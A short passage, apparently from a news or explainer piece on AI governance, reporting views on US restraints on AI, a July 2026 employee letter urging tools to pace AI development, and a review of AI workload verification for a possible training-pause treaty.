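Leicht nevertheless thinks Congress and the White House could soon be willing to restrain AI, with or without a deal with China. If progress or accidents frighten politicians and nobody has prepared a careful method, he expects them to use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models. That could slow AI suddenly, but it would not give either country a way to check on the other.

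In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in his review *Recent work on AI workload verification* that those tools were still not ready in December. He thinks a treaty to pause training now would probably require countries to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites to check compliance. With better verification tools, they could turn the data centres back on and use existing AI while training stayed paused.
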